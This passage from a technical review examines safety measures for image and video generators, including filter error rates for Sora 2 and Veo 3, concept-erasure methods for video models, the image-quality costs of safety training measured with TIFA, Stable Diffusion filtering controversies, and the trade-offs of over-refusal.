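Checking the output is harder too. An image classifier has to run 81 times to check every frame of an 81-frame clip. Checking every tenth frame takes less compute, but 60% of the time it misses a forbidden picture that lasts four frames. Checking every frame also produces more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it flags 7.8% of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure should be lower, but it would still exceed the rate for single images.

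### What Google found in Veo 3

Google monitors Veo 3 with a classifier that judges caption and clip together, because a harmless caption about a pig and a harmless clip of a person can combine into an insult. When a neutral request for "a video of a civil conflict" returns extreme gore, the developer needs a different remedy, either training the model to choose a milder scene or checking the finished clip.

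The test of 140 professions, which came from Google's work on images, showed that Veo 3 skews towards lighter skin. It can't detect stereotypes in how people move, and Google warns that video can exaggerate movement and gestures in ways that reinforce bias. A smaller qualitative test found that Veo 3 wrongly associated certain words with particular groups.

Google also tested whether Veo 3 had dangerous capabilities, such as making tutorials on basic cybersecurity skills, viral clips to raise money, or training data for harmful robots. Testers found little evidence of risk, because the model wrote text poorly, made small errors that showed clips were fake, and tended to produce cinematic footage with frequent cuts. Its videos of nuclear and explosive devices were too inaccurate to help an attacker. Its one notable ability was making "quite good" deepfakes from an uploaded image, though dedicated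 tools made better ones and gave more control, especially over speech. Most of these findings depend on weaknesses that developers are trying to fix, so each new model needs to be tested again.

### Sora 2's filters and consent rules

Before OpenAI ended its Sora video product in April 2026, it published figures on the performance of its safety filters in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Google doesn't give such figures for Veo 3. Classifiers checked prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene, and a reasoning monitor like the one for GPT-4o's images checked the finished video. OpenAI tested these filters by running thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which usually means one trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. The table shows the filters' error rates, calculated by subtraction from OpenAI's figures.

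| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Acceptable videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

These figures measure only the filters. OpenAI doesn't report how often the released model produced unsafe videos before filtering, a figure it later gave for ChatGPT Images 2.0, so readers can't estimate how many unsafe videos reached users. It also gives no separate result for sound. A transcript records the words but not whose voice speaks them, and it may leave out a scream or a gunshot.

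At launch, OpenAI's Sora 2 blocked videos of real people, except users who had opted in through a feature called cameo, which let them control how others used their likeness. It also blocked text requests for public figures, restricted uploads of photographs showing people, and did not accept uploaded video. Extra classifiers checked videos of consenting users for nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

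Safety fine-tuning couldn't replace such a rule, because whether a clip is acceptable depends on whether the person in it has agreed, and the model's weights contain no record of who agreed.

### Withholding the editing of speech

Weak control over speech limited Veo 3's deepfakes, but Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say in an existing video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) states that the company is restricting this ability "for now". Training the model to edit speech safely would be difficult because dubbing a willing speaker into another language takes the same skill as making a politician appear to say something they never said, and the clip alone doesn't show whether the speaker agreed.

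Withholding the feature prevents the harm but also prevents the dubbing, and it works only while the company controls access to the model. Google DeepMind lists varied captions in the training data, filters in the product and a watermark as the safety measures for Omni Flash. It reports no safety scores and doesn't mention safety fine-tuning.

### Harmless inputs, harmful clip

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for cases in which an image and a prompt become harmful when combined, such as a photograph of two presidential candidates with an instruction to make them hug. It has 392 image-prompt pairs in ten categories. GPT-4o scored the unsafety of each resulting video from several of its frames, with higher scores being worse.

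| Category | I2VGen-XL | CogVideoX | Open-Sora-Plan | Gen-3 Turbo | Kling 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 37.2 | 70.8 | 36.4 | 25.3 | 15.8 |
| Privacy | 27.2 | 48.8 | 25.9 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Illegal activities | 33.6 | 56.4 | 45.3 | 23.3 | 34.1 |
| Celebrities and politics | 27.4 | 51.1 | 22.4 | 10.3 | 21.2 |
| Violence | 46.1 | 64.7 | 50.4 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| Copyright and trademarks | 33.7 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
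| Hate and discrimination | 16.0 | 19.7 | 21.5 | 9.4 | 13.2 |
| Misinformation | 9.2 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 1.0 | 23.2 |
| Sexual content | 45.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 19.0 | 42.0 |
| Animal cruelty | 34.2 | 37.8 | 33.5 | 18.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 31.0 | 44.5 | 33.6 | 17.1 | 24.7 |

The two commercial models, Gen-3 Turbo and Kling, did best on safety, but their services also rejected some requests, so the scores don't measure the models alone. A low unsafety score can also mean the model failed to make the video. Gen-3 Turbo had the lowest average scores for unsafety and quality (46.9 out of 100 for quality), while CogVideoX had the highest for both (66.8 for quality). *T2VSafetyBench* (2024), which uses text prompts and 12 categories, also found a trade-off between usability and safety.

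Ma and colleagues report that filters that check only the text or only the image failed 80% of the time across seven of the categories. This supports Google's decision to judge the caption and clip together, though some of the prompts, such as one for a stabbing, are openly violent. All five models are also old by 2026 standards.

### Image methods on video models

*FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether concept erasure carries over to video. It applied four image methods to Wan2.1, a video model with public weights, to erase ten kinds of object at once. The results leave out one of the ten, a fish, because Wan2.1 couldn't draw it even before erasure. An image classifier scored how clearly the object appeared in each frame. FVD is the video counterpart of FID, and lower is better.

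The unedited model scored 77.8 out of 100 for object presence and 147.3 for FVD, and the table compares each method with it.

| Method | Object presence left (0–100) | Reduction in presence | Increase in FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.6 | 8% | 23% |
| ESD-x | 66.4 | 15% | 50% |
| ESD-u | 63.5 | 18% | 72% |
| MACE | 54.0 | 31% | 43% |
| FADE | 4.9 | 94% | 8% |

None of the image methods removed even a third of the objects' presence, and all of them made the videos worse.

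Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*, obtained a very different result with ESD on HunyuanVideo, another model with public weights. A version of ESD adapted to video reduced the share of unsafe clips on prompts for nudity from 53.1% to 1.8%, the lowest of any method they tested. But it also greatly changed other aspects of the clips. On a scale where 1 means that a clip looks the same as the original model's, ESD scored 0.20 and their own method 0.65. With ESD, a score for the amount of motion in the clips fell from 48 to 37.

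The number of concepts probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, tested an earlier video method, T2VUnlearning, on a single model. The unwanted object remained in 4.4% of frames when they erased one kind of object at a time and in 32.1% when they erased five at once. Image methods can apparently suppress a single concept in video, with some damage to the scene, but a content policy covers hundreds of concepts.

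*T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why image methods fail on video models. The first is that methods such as UCE edit cross-attention layers, which several newer video models lack because they process text and video in the same attention layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since UCE did worst on Wan2.1, which has cross-attention. The second is that video prompts are usually long, because a language model adds detail to the user's request. After Ye and colleagues erased "beagle dog", the model could still draw a beagle when the prompt placed it on a grassy lawn. Pham and colleagues found much the same weakness in image models, so it isn't specific to video.

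New architectures may hinder the transfer of image methods to video as much as the added dimension of time does. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that older erasure methods often fail on recent flow-matching transformers, for both images and video. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a video model separates a concept clearly from others only at certain depths of the network. A method that edits the layers that worked in Stable Diffusion may therefore edit the wrong ones in a video model.

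### Concepts that return for a few frames

Erasure in video can also fail in a way that has no equivalent in still images. Li and colleagues found that an erased object sometimes reappears for a few frames mid-clip. Averaging over frames hides this, because an object visible in 4 frames out of 80 has an average presence of only 5%. The safety test in *VBench++* (2024) would pass such a clip, because it counts a video as unsafe only when classifiers flag more than half of the frames.

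A stricter measure counts a clip as a failure if any frame shows the concept. When Liao and colleagues erased objects with their own method, the object remained in 1.4% of frames on one model. The share of clips that failed ranged from 8% to 17% across three models.

FADE trains against this failure directly. It begins with an edit like UCE's, then adds an adapter for each concept, whose strength varies with the position in the clip and the stage of denoising. For each frame $f$, training measures the squared error $\delta_f$ between the model's prediction and a target like ESD's. One of its losses averages only the $k$ worst frames:

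$$L_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{worst } k}\delta_f$$

Suppose four frames have an error of 0.01 and a fifth has 0.21. The average is 0.05, but with $k = 1$ the loss is 0.21, so training concentrates on the frame where the concept still appears. When Li and colleagues made the adapters treat every frame alike, average object presence fell slightly, from 4.9 to 4.2, but the gap between the worst frame and the average rose from 2.7 to 8.5, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the worse version.

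Nudity was harder to remove than objects. FADE reduced the share of frames with nudity from 84% to 19%, which is still high for a product. Motion smoothness hardly changed, falling from 98.5 to 97.9.

CleanVideo leaves the original weights fixed and adds small modules that push the model's internal representation towards a safe substitute, such as a clothed person. The strength of the push depends on the emerging picture, the stage of denoising and the prompt.

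$$g = \sigma(z_{\text{picture}})\;\sigma(z_{\text{time}})\;\sigma(z_{\text{text}})$$

If all three factors are 0.9, the strength is 0.73. If an innocent prompt lowers the prompt factor to 0.05, the strength falls to 0.04, so an ordinary beach scene should stay almost unchanged. On sexual prompts, Liao and colleagues reduced the share of videos with nudity from 20.3% to 1.7% on one version of CogVideoX and from 26.8% to 7.5% on HunyuanVideo. On ordinary prompts, CogVideoX's smoothness score again barely changed, but its score for depicting human actions fell from 0.94 to 0.90.

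Smoothness is a weak measure of motion quality, because a frozen clip is perfectly smooth. ESD's clips in the FOMO experiment were almost exactly as smooth as the original model's, although they moved much less.

### Erasing an action

Most of this research treats a video as a series of pictures that may each contain something forbidden. Rudnik and colleagues also tried to erase movements. They identified the parts of HunyuanVideo's attention layers whose output differs most from frame to frame, and trained an adapter to redirect only those parts from, for example, dancing to standing. Across six movements, the share of clips showing the unwanted movement fell from 97% to 12.5%. It fell from 95% to 0% for fighting, but only from 100% to 20% for running. The samples look small, since the published rates for individual movements are all multiples of 5%.

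Their method also reduced violent clips from 59% to 8% and gore from 67% to 15%, but it reduced racist clips only from 58% to 29%. Whether content is hateful depends on context, which also made hateful content hard to filter from the training data of image models.

FOMO is designed mainly to keep the rest of the scene unchanged, which makes it less effective at removing unsafe content. On one set of nudity prompts, a version without the scene-preserving loss left 4% of clips unsafe. Adding that loss raised the figure to 26%, but also raised similarity to the original clips from 0.54 to 0.68. Rudnik and colleagues call this the best balance, but a developer whose priority is safety would probably choose the version without the loss.

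Results also vary between studies. On prompts describing nudity in detail, Ye and colleagues report that T2VUnlearning reduced nudity on HunyuanVideo from 78% to 13%, whereas Rudnik and colleagues measured a fall from 80% to 30%. Ye and colleagues counted frames that a nudity detector flagged, while Rudnik and colleagues counted whole clips that a vision-language model judged unsafe. The results of every study here favour its own method, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

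### Preference training

Preference optimisation suits broad policies in image models, but there is less published evidence on its use for safety in video models. The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) describes several methods that train video generators on preferences, for example to make movement physically plausible. It warns that such training is often unstable and expensive.

*VPO* (2025) applies preference training to safety, but it trains a language model to rewrite the user's prompt and leaves the generator unchanged. It assesses only the rewritten text for safety and scores the videos for quality, so the training would not detect a harmless prompt that produces a harmful clip. SafeSora, a collection of human preferences about generated videos, was built for safety alignment and may be suitable for training a generator directly, but the studies of FOMO and CleanVideo use it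 only as a source of test prompts.

### A test of whether image methods suffice

The evidence from companies and from academic researchers hardly overlaps. Google tested Veo 3's content safety with filters switched on and gives no violation rates. OpenAI's figures for Sora 2 measure filters, and Google DeepMind gives no safety figures for Omni Flash. Nearly all the evidence about trained behaviour therefore comes from academic studies of models with public weights. These studies mostly check the frames for nudity, objects and artistic styles, and don't score sound.

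A better test would compare two copies of one video generator that also produces sound. Researchers would train the first copy with an unmodified image method and the second with the same method plus additions for video, such as the worst-frame loss and examples of harmful actions. The training would cover the same long list of concepts for both copies. People would watch whole clips with all filters off and the sound on, and count any violation, however brief. The prompts would cover nudity, violent actions, harmful speech, and pairs of a harmless image and a harmless instruction. The researchers would also measure how much the clips move, so that neither copy could score well by producing motionless clips.

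If the first copy did as well as the second on every set of prompts, image methods would be enough. If it did as well only on nudity, developers could keep using image methods for what a single frame can show and focus on actions and speech. The nudity-only result seems more likely, because ESD removed nearly all nudity from HunyuanVideo, but none of these studies shows an unmodified image method removing an action.

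## What safety training costs in image quality

Papers that introduce a safety method usually report that it does little harm to ordinary pictures. DUO, for example, left FID almost unchanged. Critics say the usual scores miss much of the damage. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the quality measures used to evaluate twelve safety methods. Ten were evaluated with both FID and CLIPScore, and the other two with only one of them. Neither score measures whether a picture contains the right number of objects or whether each object is the right colour.

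### Three dogs instead of four

Suppose a safety-trained model draws three dogs whenever a prompt specifies four. FID compares generated pictures with real ones without using the prompts, so it doesn't penalize a realistic picture of three dogs. Even if one of the features used to compute the score varied with the number of dogs, few pictures would be affected. If that feature changes by 1 for 100 of 10,000 pictures, its mean changes by 0.01, which adds only 0.0001 to the part of FID that compares means.

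CLIPScore does use the prompt, but it reduces the prompt and the picture to one list of numbers each, and CLIP is poor at counting. If each list had only two numbers, the first for "dogs" and the second for how many, a prompt for four dogs might be (10, 4) and a picture of three dogs (10, 3). The cosine between them would be 0.996, compared with 1 for a correct picture, and the scores of two correct pictures could easily differ by more than that. In examples from Yousaf and colleagues, pictures with a missing yellow beak or the wrong vases even received higher CLIPScores than the correct ones.

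### Testing a picture with questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test based on questions about the picture. A language model splits the prompt into elements and sorts them into twelve categories, such as food, counting, colour and spatial relations. It then writes two questions about each element, one whose answer is "yes" and one that is multiple-choice. "A photo of four dogs" has the elements "photo", "four" and "dogs", so the model writes six questions, including "Are there four dogs?" and "How many dogs are there?" A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the system drops those on which the two models' answers differ.

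A vision model then answers the remaining questions by looking at the picture. The score is the share of the $N$ answers that match the prompt:

$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_i\text{ from picture} = \text{answer}_i\text{ from prompt}\right]$$

The picture of three dogs gets both counting questions wrong and scores 4/6 = 0.67.

To validate the test, Hu and colleagues had people rate how well 800 pictures matched their prompts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with TIFA and 0.33 with CLIPScore. The best vision model agreed with people on only 84.5% of the questions. TIFA also ignores how well a picture is drawn, so a picture of a woman lying on grass could get full marks even if she had three arms.

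### What eight safety methods cost

Yousaf and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on TIFA's 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, before and after applying each of eight methods. Of the methods new to this comparison, DES and AdvUnlearn retrain the text encoder, while STEREO erases concepts from the denoising network. SAGE, in the last row, is the researchers' own method. Higher is better in every column except FID and the final one, which gives the share of images with nudity on I2P's ordinary sexual prompts.

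| Method | TIFA, all questions | Food | Counting | Activities | Spatial relations | CLIPScore | FID | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 84.1 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 52.9 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 34.3% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 50.9 | 26.0 | 17.5 | 6.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 73.9 | 82.3 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 50.4 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 20.8% |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 63.5 | 51.7 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.2% |
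| STEREO | 69.9 | 79.4 | 61.9 | 58.3 | 48.2 | 24.6 | 21.7 | 1.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 41.9 | 23.9 | 20.7 | 1.1% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 47.4 | 23.8 | 24.9 | 6.3% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 58.5 | 55.9 | 46.1 | 43.7 | 22.4 | 32.3 | 17.9% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 24.0% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 53.8 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |

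All eight existing methods lowered the TIFA score, by between 1.5 and 16.2 points. DES best illustrates the critics' complaint. Its FID was better than the original model's and its CLIPScore fell by only 1 point, yet its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points overall and 13.0 on food. That is about 118 more wrong answers on the benchmark's 911 food questions, far too many to be chance. A developer would have had little reason to check food, which has no obvious connection with nudity. CLIPScore would not have revealed the problem either, since it was about the same for food as for every other category.

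The coarse scores still have some use, since CLIPScore ranks the eight methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. But it is a mistake to treat a one-point fall in CLIPScore as negligible or to assume that the loss is spread evenly over all subjects.

RECE appears to improve the drawing of shapes, from 58.0 to 66.7, but TIFA has only 69 questions about shapes, so the gain is six answers. The heavy losses for Safe-CLIP may partly reflect how the researchers set it up. Its CLIPScore was 22.3 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but elsewhere the same researchers list 25.7 for it on the closely related version 1.5. Friedrich and colleagues also saw almost no change in quality with this encoder, but they trained their generators with it from the start. Putting a new encoder into a finished generator may do more damage, because the denoising network learned to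 work with the old one. Yousaf also led the work on SafeR-CLIP, which did almost as badly, so bias against competitors does not fully explain the losses.

Scores fell on other tests too. On GenEval, which checks objects, colours and counts, the original model scored 60.8, DES 56.7 and MACE 36.2. On 100 long prompts, averaging 66 words, DES lowered the score from 56.1 to 44.5, a loss of about a fifth. The loss on long prompts may matter more in practice, because many current products use a language model to expand the user's request into a long prompt.

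### When prompts move too close together

According to Yousaf and colleagues, retraining the text encoder for safety damages image quality because it changes the distances between prompt embeddings. The generator can only draw "three dogs" and "four dogs" differently if their embeddings differ. Safety training moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards those of safe ones, but it can also move those of harmless prompts closer together.

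They measure the spread of $B$ harmless prompts as the average squared distance of their embeddings $z_i$ from the mean embedding $\bar z$:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2$$

Suppose two prompts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5) and the spread is 0.5. If training moves the second embedding to (0.28, 0.96), the spread falls to 0.36, or 72% of its original value. AdvUnlearn also reduced the spread to about 72% of its original value, while DES reduced it to 80%.

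The second measure is how many of a prompt's nearest neighbours stay the same after training. Yousaf and colleagues divide the number of neighbours that appear both before and after training by the number that appear at either point. A prompt that keeps four of its five neighbours scores 4/6 = 0.67. DES averaged 0.52. Across TIFA's question categories, scores fell most where the spread had shrunk most (a correlation of −0.86) and where neighbours had changed most (−0.90).

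With only eleven categories, these correlations don't prove that the collapse caused the errors. The collapse also can't explain every loss in the table, because MACE, which doesn't retrain the text encoder, still lost 13.7 points.

### A training term that preserves the distances

Methods like DES already try to protect harmless prompts by keeping each one close to its old position. But many small, independent movements can still change which prompts are similar to each other. SAGE, short for Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization, adds two terms to the loss used by DES:

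$$L = L_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_u L_{\text{util}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{spread}} + \lambda_l L_{\text{local}}$$

The first two terms come from DES. $L_{\text{safe}}$ moves unsafe prompts towards safe targets, and $L_{\text{util}}$ keeps each harmless prompt near its old position. The third is a penalty for losing spread:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\; S_0 - S_\theta)$$

Here $S_0$ is the original encoder's spread and $S_\theta$ is the new encoder's. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. An increase in spread carries no penalty.

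The fourth term compares the similarities $s(i,j)$ between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours in the original encoder:

$$L_{\text{local}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in K}\hat s_\theta(i,j)\,\hat s_0(i,j)$$

$K$ is the set of these pairs. Hats mark similarities rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the sum is the correlation between the new and old similarities. The loss is 0 if the pattern of similarities is unchanged and 1 if they are uncorrelated with the old ones.

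The original similarities include links between harmless prompts and nudity, so SAGE adds the original embedding of the word "nudity" to each prompt's new embedding before calculating the new similarities. In a smaller test, adversarial prompts produced nudity 1.1% of the time with this step and 4.3% without it.

SAGE recovered 3.8 of the 4.7 points that DES lost, and nearly all of the loss on food, without producing more nudity on ordinary sexual prompts. On the long prompts it scored 53.0, much closer to the original's 56.1. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the correlations, because the researchers changed the distances and the errors fell. The local term alone brought TIFA to 76.0 and the spread term alone to 74.5, so keeping the right neighbours seems to matter more than keeping the overall spread.

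On the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE lost 3.4 points, almost four times as much as on version 1.4. AlignGuard, the preference-training method, lost 3.2 points but was much less effective than SAGE against adversarial prompts. SAGE applies only to methods that retrain the text encoder, and the developer has to name the unsafe concept in advance.

### One score for quality and safety

Ruan and colleagues also criticise the usual way of evaluating safety methods, but their answer, the Unified Alignment Score, combines quality and safety in one number:

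$$\text{UAS} = \tfrac12\,\sigma(R - 19.31) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-2.62 - C)$$

$R$ is PickScore, the quality score used to train T2I-SPO, and $C$ is the safety cost, where lower is safer. The two constants are the averages for a model without safety training. On sexual prompts, T2I-SPO had $R = 19.38$ and $C = -8.14$, for a score of ½ × 0.517 + ½ × 0.996 = 0.757. UCE had $R = 18.90$ and $C = -7.50$, for a score of ½ × 0.399 + ½ × 0.992 = 0.696. The safety terms are almost equal because the sigmoid flattens near 1, so once a model is fairly safe by this measure, the score mostly reflects quality.

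Averaging can also give a model without safety training a higher score than one with it. On the full set of I2P prompts, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.696 and AlignGuard scored 0.690, although classifiers had flagged more than 2.5 times as many of the unmodified model's images.

The score also doesn't measure what ordinary users lose, because Ruan and colleagues calculated it on harmful prompts. They tested harmless prompts separately, and on one set T2I-SPO's PickScore was 20.4, against 20.5 for the original model, and its CLIPScore was 27.0, against 27.5. Another preference model, ImageReward, rated T2I-SPO's pictures above the original's and AlignGuard's below them. These results support the claim that T2I-SPO keeps pictures attractive. They don't show whether it still draws four dogs when the prompt asks for four, because each score is a single number for the whole picture.

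### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its filter

The best-known complaints about quality concern data filtering. Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said an open model couldn't safely learn about both children and pornography, so one had to be left out.

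Users protested several changes at once, including the model's reduced ability to imitate named artists. Mostaque attributed this to the way the new version encoded data and said the company had not filtered the artists out (Fortune, 2022).

Two weeks later, Stability AI released version 2.1. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. It said the new data had improved images of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes.

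The filter used a classifier's estimate of the probability that an image was unsafe. According to the model card on Hugging Face, the threshold for version 2.0 was 0.1, so the filter would have removed a beach photograph with an estimate of 0.3. For most of the additional training that produced version 2.1, Stability AI raised the threshold to 0.98, which excluded only images that the classifier was almost certain were unsafe. The company reported better anatomy and hands.

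This is good evidence that the strict filter removed many harmless pictures of people, because it comes from the developer, who had access to the data. It is weaker evidence about how much the filter harmed the model, because version 2.1 also had more data and up to 220,000 more training steps. A fair test would have given version 2.0 the same extra training with the old threshold. The model card in Microsoft's catalogue warns that version 2.1 may not draw faces and people properly. On TIFA, however, version 2.1 did better than the less strictly filtered 1.5 in most categories, so the other improvements outweighed any harm from the filter, at least on the things TIFA measures.

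### The malformed bodies of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

Stability AI launched Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024 and claimed success with realistic hands and faces in *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*. Users soon posted pictures of people with badly deformed bodies, and many of them blamed censorship, as PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) reported. 404 Media described the same theory, that the company had filtered adult content out of the training data, so the model had learned too little about anatomy. Techzine called this speculation.

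Stability AI's *License Update* gave a narrower explanation, attributing the problems mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". That fits the users' theory, because a filter for adult images could easily remove many pictures of people lying down. But the update doesn't explain why those poses were rare. They may have been uncommon in the original collection, or in the synthetic pictures that, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, the company also used. The model was also fine-tuned on 30 million attractive images and 3 million preference images, which could have narrowed its range of poses.

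In October, Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* conceded that the earlier model had not fully met the company's standards. It described changes to the architecture and training procedure but didn't mention a looser filter. So nobody has shown publicly that filtering caused the deformed bodies. Stability AI could have tested the theory by counting the rare poses before and after filtering, and by training a small model on each version of the data.

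### Where the costs fall

Filtering the training data makes a model worse at generating subjects that appear in the same pictures as the forbidden material, and the damage depends on how much the filter removes. Friedrich and colleagues found that removing 1.2% of the data did not measurably worsen FID or CLIPScore, whereas removing 38% in the *Pristine Models* experiment made the model noticeably worse at following prompts. A developer can predict some of this damage by checking which harmless pictures the filter rejects, and can repair it by relaxing the filter and continuing to train.

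Changing the weights has less predictable effects, as the loss on food shows, and it affects every user. Safe Latent Diffusion does not change the weights, but it still lowered the TIFA score by 2.4 points because it also alters the denoising of ordinary prompts. Turning it off restores the original quality.

A filter outside the model doesn't alter the pictures it lets through. In Ruan and colleagues' test, switching on Stable Diffusion's own filter cut the share of inappropriate pictures for sexual prompts from 31.9% to 10.0%. The average PickScore fell slightly, from 19.33 to 19.05, presumably because blocked pictures score badly. The main drawback is for people whose harmless pictures are blocked. *Safe Latent Diffusion* left this filter out of its own evaluation because it raised too many false alarms.

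### A test on a current model

Nearly all of these measurements come from versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022. To measure how much safety fine-tuning reduces image quality in a current generator, its developer could make two copies of the checkpoint saved just before that training. One copy would get the safety training. The other would get the same amount of training on harmless pictures with no safety objective, because any further training changes a model. The developer would then turn off all filters and generate several pictures per prompt with the original and both copies, using the same starting noise for all three.

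TIFA's prompts average about ten words, and a current generator may draw most of them correctly, which would leave little room to detect a loss. The test therefore needs long, detailed prompts. They should cover harmless subjects close to the forbidden ones, such as swimmers, wrestlers, surgery and people lying down, and distant ones such as food. A vision model could answer the questions, with people checking a sample. Other people, who don't know which copy of the model made each picture, would look for malformed bodies.

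Each category needs enough questions. If the two copies' answers differ in correctness on 10% of them, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 2 points between the copies with 900 questions, and nearly 8 points with 69. If no category fell by more than 2 or 3 points compared with the second copy, and the bodies looked equally sound, the claim that safety training barely reduces image quality would hold for that model. A 13-point loss in even one category would support the critics. Only the developer can run this test unless it also releases the checkpoint from before safety training, which a company worried about misuse has good reason not to do.

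## When models refuse too much or too little

Quality scores cover only the pictures a system delivers, so they leave out the harmless requests it refuses and don't show which harmful ones it should have refused. Google notes in its Veo report that a system that refused everything would be useless. But a system that is too lenient harms people who may never have used it, such as the women and children in photographs that users asked Grok to sexualise.

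### What users get instead of the picture

A request that meets a safety measure can end in four ways.

| Outcome | Usual cause | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in words | The chat model declines before generation starts | A sentence, sometimes with a reason |
| Blocked generation | A filter stops the prompt, the upload or the finished picture | An error, a black image or nothing |
| Silently altered picture | Software rewrites the prompt, or safety training steers the picture away from part of it | A picture that doesn't quite match the request |
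| Safe completion | A reasoning model plans and draws a harmless version | A picture without the forbidden part, with or without an explanation |

Users often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request, because a chat product can report a filter's block in its own words. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 and separated the two cases. Most of GPT-5's refusals to write text came from the model itself, while every block on image generation in both products happened at the system level.

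Users can't always tell from an error message whether a safety filter blocked their request. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) found that Google's Nano Banana returned the code "UNKNOWN" for prompts that other services reported as filtered content. Silent alterations are even harder to recognise, because generators also ignore instructions for reasons unrelated to safety. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Dai, Liu and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation" and got a man in every picture. The likely cause is a stereotype in the training data, but a user might equally suspect a hidden rule.

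### Moving one filter's threshold

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and a filter blocks every request that scores above a threshold. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 999 (0.1%) | 59% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 9,990 (1%) | 92% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 49,950 (5%) | 98% |

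If $\pi$ is the harmful share of requests, $r$ the filter's recall and $f$ the share of harmless requests it blocks, the last column is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi r}$$

At the middle threshold, the filter allows 99% of harmless requests and blocks 90% of harmful ones. Yet 92% of the requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones.

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 200 more harmful requests but also blocks 8,991 more harmless ones, about 45 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 blocks about 500 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. A developer might accept that many wrongful blocks to prevent a sexual image of a real person, but hardly to prevent a gory cartoon, so it makes little sense to use one threshold for all categories.

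The trade-off also depends on how common harmful requests are. If they were ten times as common, the two steps would wrongly block about 4.5 and 50 requests for each additional harmful one they caught. A strict filter therefore looks much better on a test set where half the prompts are harmful than it would in ordinary use.

### A benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built *OVERT*, which they describe as the first large benchmark of over-refusal in image generators. Its 4,600 prompts include one for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

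For seven of the nine categories, the researchers started with harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn them into image descriptions. The existing questions about violence and discrimination were too mild, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those categories. Gemini then removed any prompt it considered harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and, in every category, judged more than 92% of those Gemini had passed to be harmless. Finally, the researchers gave each prompt eight times to Chameleon, an older model that can refuse in words, and kept the prompts it refused often enough.

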